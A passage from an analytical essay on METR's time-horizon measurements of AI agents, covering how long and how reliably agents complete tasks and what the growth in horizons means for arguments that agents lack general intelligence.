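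OpenAI's November update complicates the claim that horizons are flat. Its agents' success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Applying METR's formula to these pairs gives a rough idea of the horizons, if each range counts as its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours):

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
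|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Naam's slow growth and OpenAI's rapid progress could therefore both accurately describe the same agents. The 80% figures are less reliable because they come from extending a line through two points to much shorter tasks. They happen to match Naam's figure for OpenAI, which he reached by a different method.

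If the pattern is real, agents are finishing more long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. That would be a problem for anyone who wants an agent to run a shop, where many small jobs have to go right. Success also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Monitoring is closer to the long, easy work at which the vending agents failed, so the high rate there counts in the agents' favour, though it doesn't show how long each job lasted.

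METR has also tried measuring agents on an open-ended project, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and METR estimated that they spend about $2,500 worth of effort for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to find further gains. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a person get equal results for the money. Estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%.

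Agents tend to do well on small budgets and fall behind people as budgets grow. An agent that lost track of its earlier experiments would show this pattern, but so would one that ran out of good ideas. The person who maintains the project thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle but many weren't very original, which suggests that a lack of good ideas was at least part of the problem. The volunteers told METR that they spent most of their own time on ideas that failed.

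### Why the trend still counts

The best defence of METR's graph is that its main result, the trend, doesn't depend on the exact figure for any model. The tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so misjudging a task's length by a factor of two or three barely changes the slope. It also makes little difference to the slope whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. In its January note, METR stands by the slope and advises against reading much into small differences between models.

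Time horizons have also kept growing, and in the year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet they grew faster than Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated. A doubling time of seven months, starting from that model's one hour, would have put the best model at about 3.3 hours a year later. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, or about 7 without the public tasks.

Time horizons are growing outside software too. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work, and METR reports similar exponential trends at very different levels. Horizons for maths were close to those for software, while horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision were up to 100 times shorter. A 100-fold gap is about 6.6 doublings, so at four to seven months per doubling, computer use would reach today's software horizon in roughly two to four years.

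There is at least one exception, where task length apparently had little effect on success. When OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't predict whether a model could do it, though price should roughly follow the hours an engineer needs. The METR researcher who reports this says he still doesn't know why.

### How the growth bears on each version of the objection

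How much this growth weakens the constitutive version depends largely on whether its supporters specify a task length. If general intelligence requires carrying a goal through a day's work, the best models now do this about half the time on self-contained software tasks. If it requires a month's work, no model has a measured horizon that long, but the objection will eventually fail if the trend continues. If any finite horizon is too short, growth in measured horizons cannot settle the question.

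A supporter may instead care about what happens during that time. If pursuing a goal means coping with cancelled bookings, misleading suppliers and a manager who changes her mind, more doublings on METR's 2026 task set wouldn't meet the condition, because those tasks include almost none of this. Evidence would have to come from longer projects involving other people, such as the shops and cafés, where agents have improved but still need supervision.

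The growth is more damaging to the evidential version, which claims that agents lack some general ability, such as noticing their own errors. A system with no such ability could hardly finish repairing a faulty program when the job would take a human hours. But an agent repairing software gets error messages or failed tests that show something is wrong. Luna had no such signal to reread its attendance policy, and the vending agent had none to show that its delivery was merely late. METR's results fit an agent that corrects errors when a test fails and often overlooks them when nothing prompts it to look. A critic who wants to keep the third premise would do better to claim that agents lack the narrower ability to notice errors without a prompt.

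The growth in time horizons is the strongest reply to the claim that agents must always break down at some particular task length. GPT-4 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person three and a half minutes, and within three years other language models had the same chance on tasks that take a full working day. Better training contributed to this growth, though critics can fairly credit some of it to better harnesses. The models still write one token at a time, as they did in 2023, so that design did not prevent the growth.
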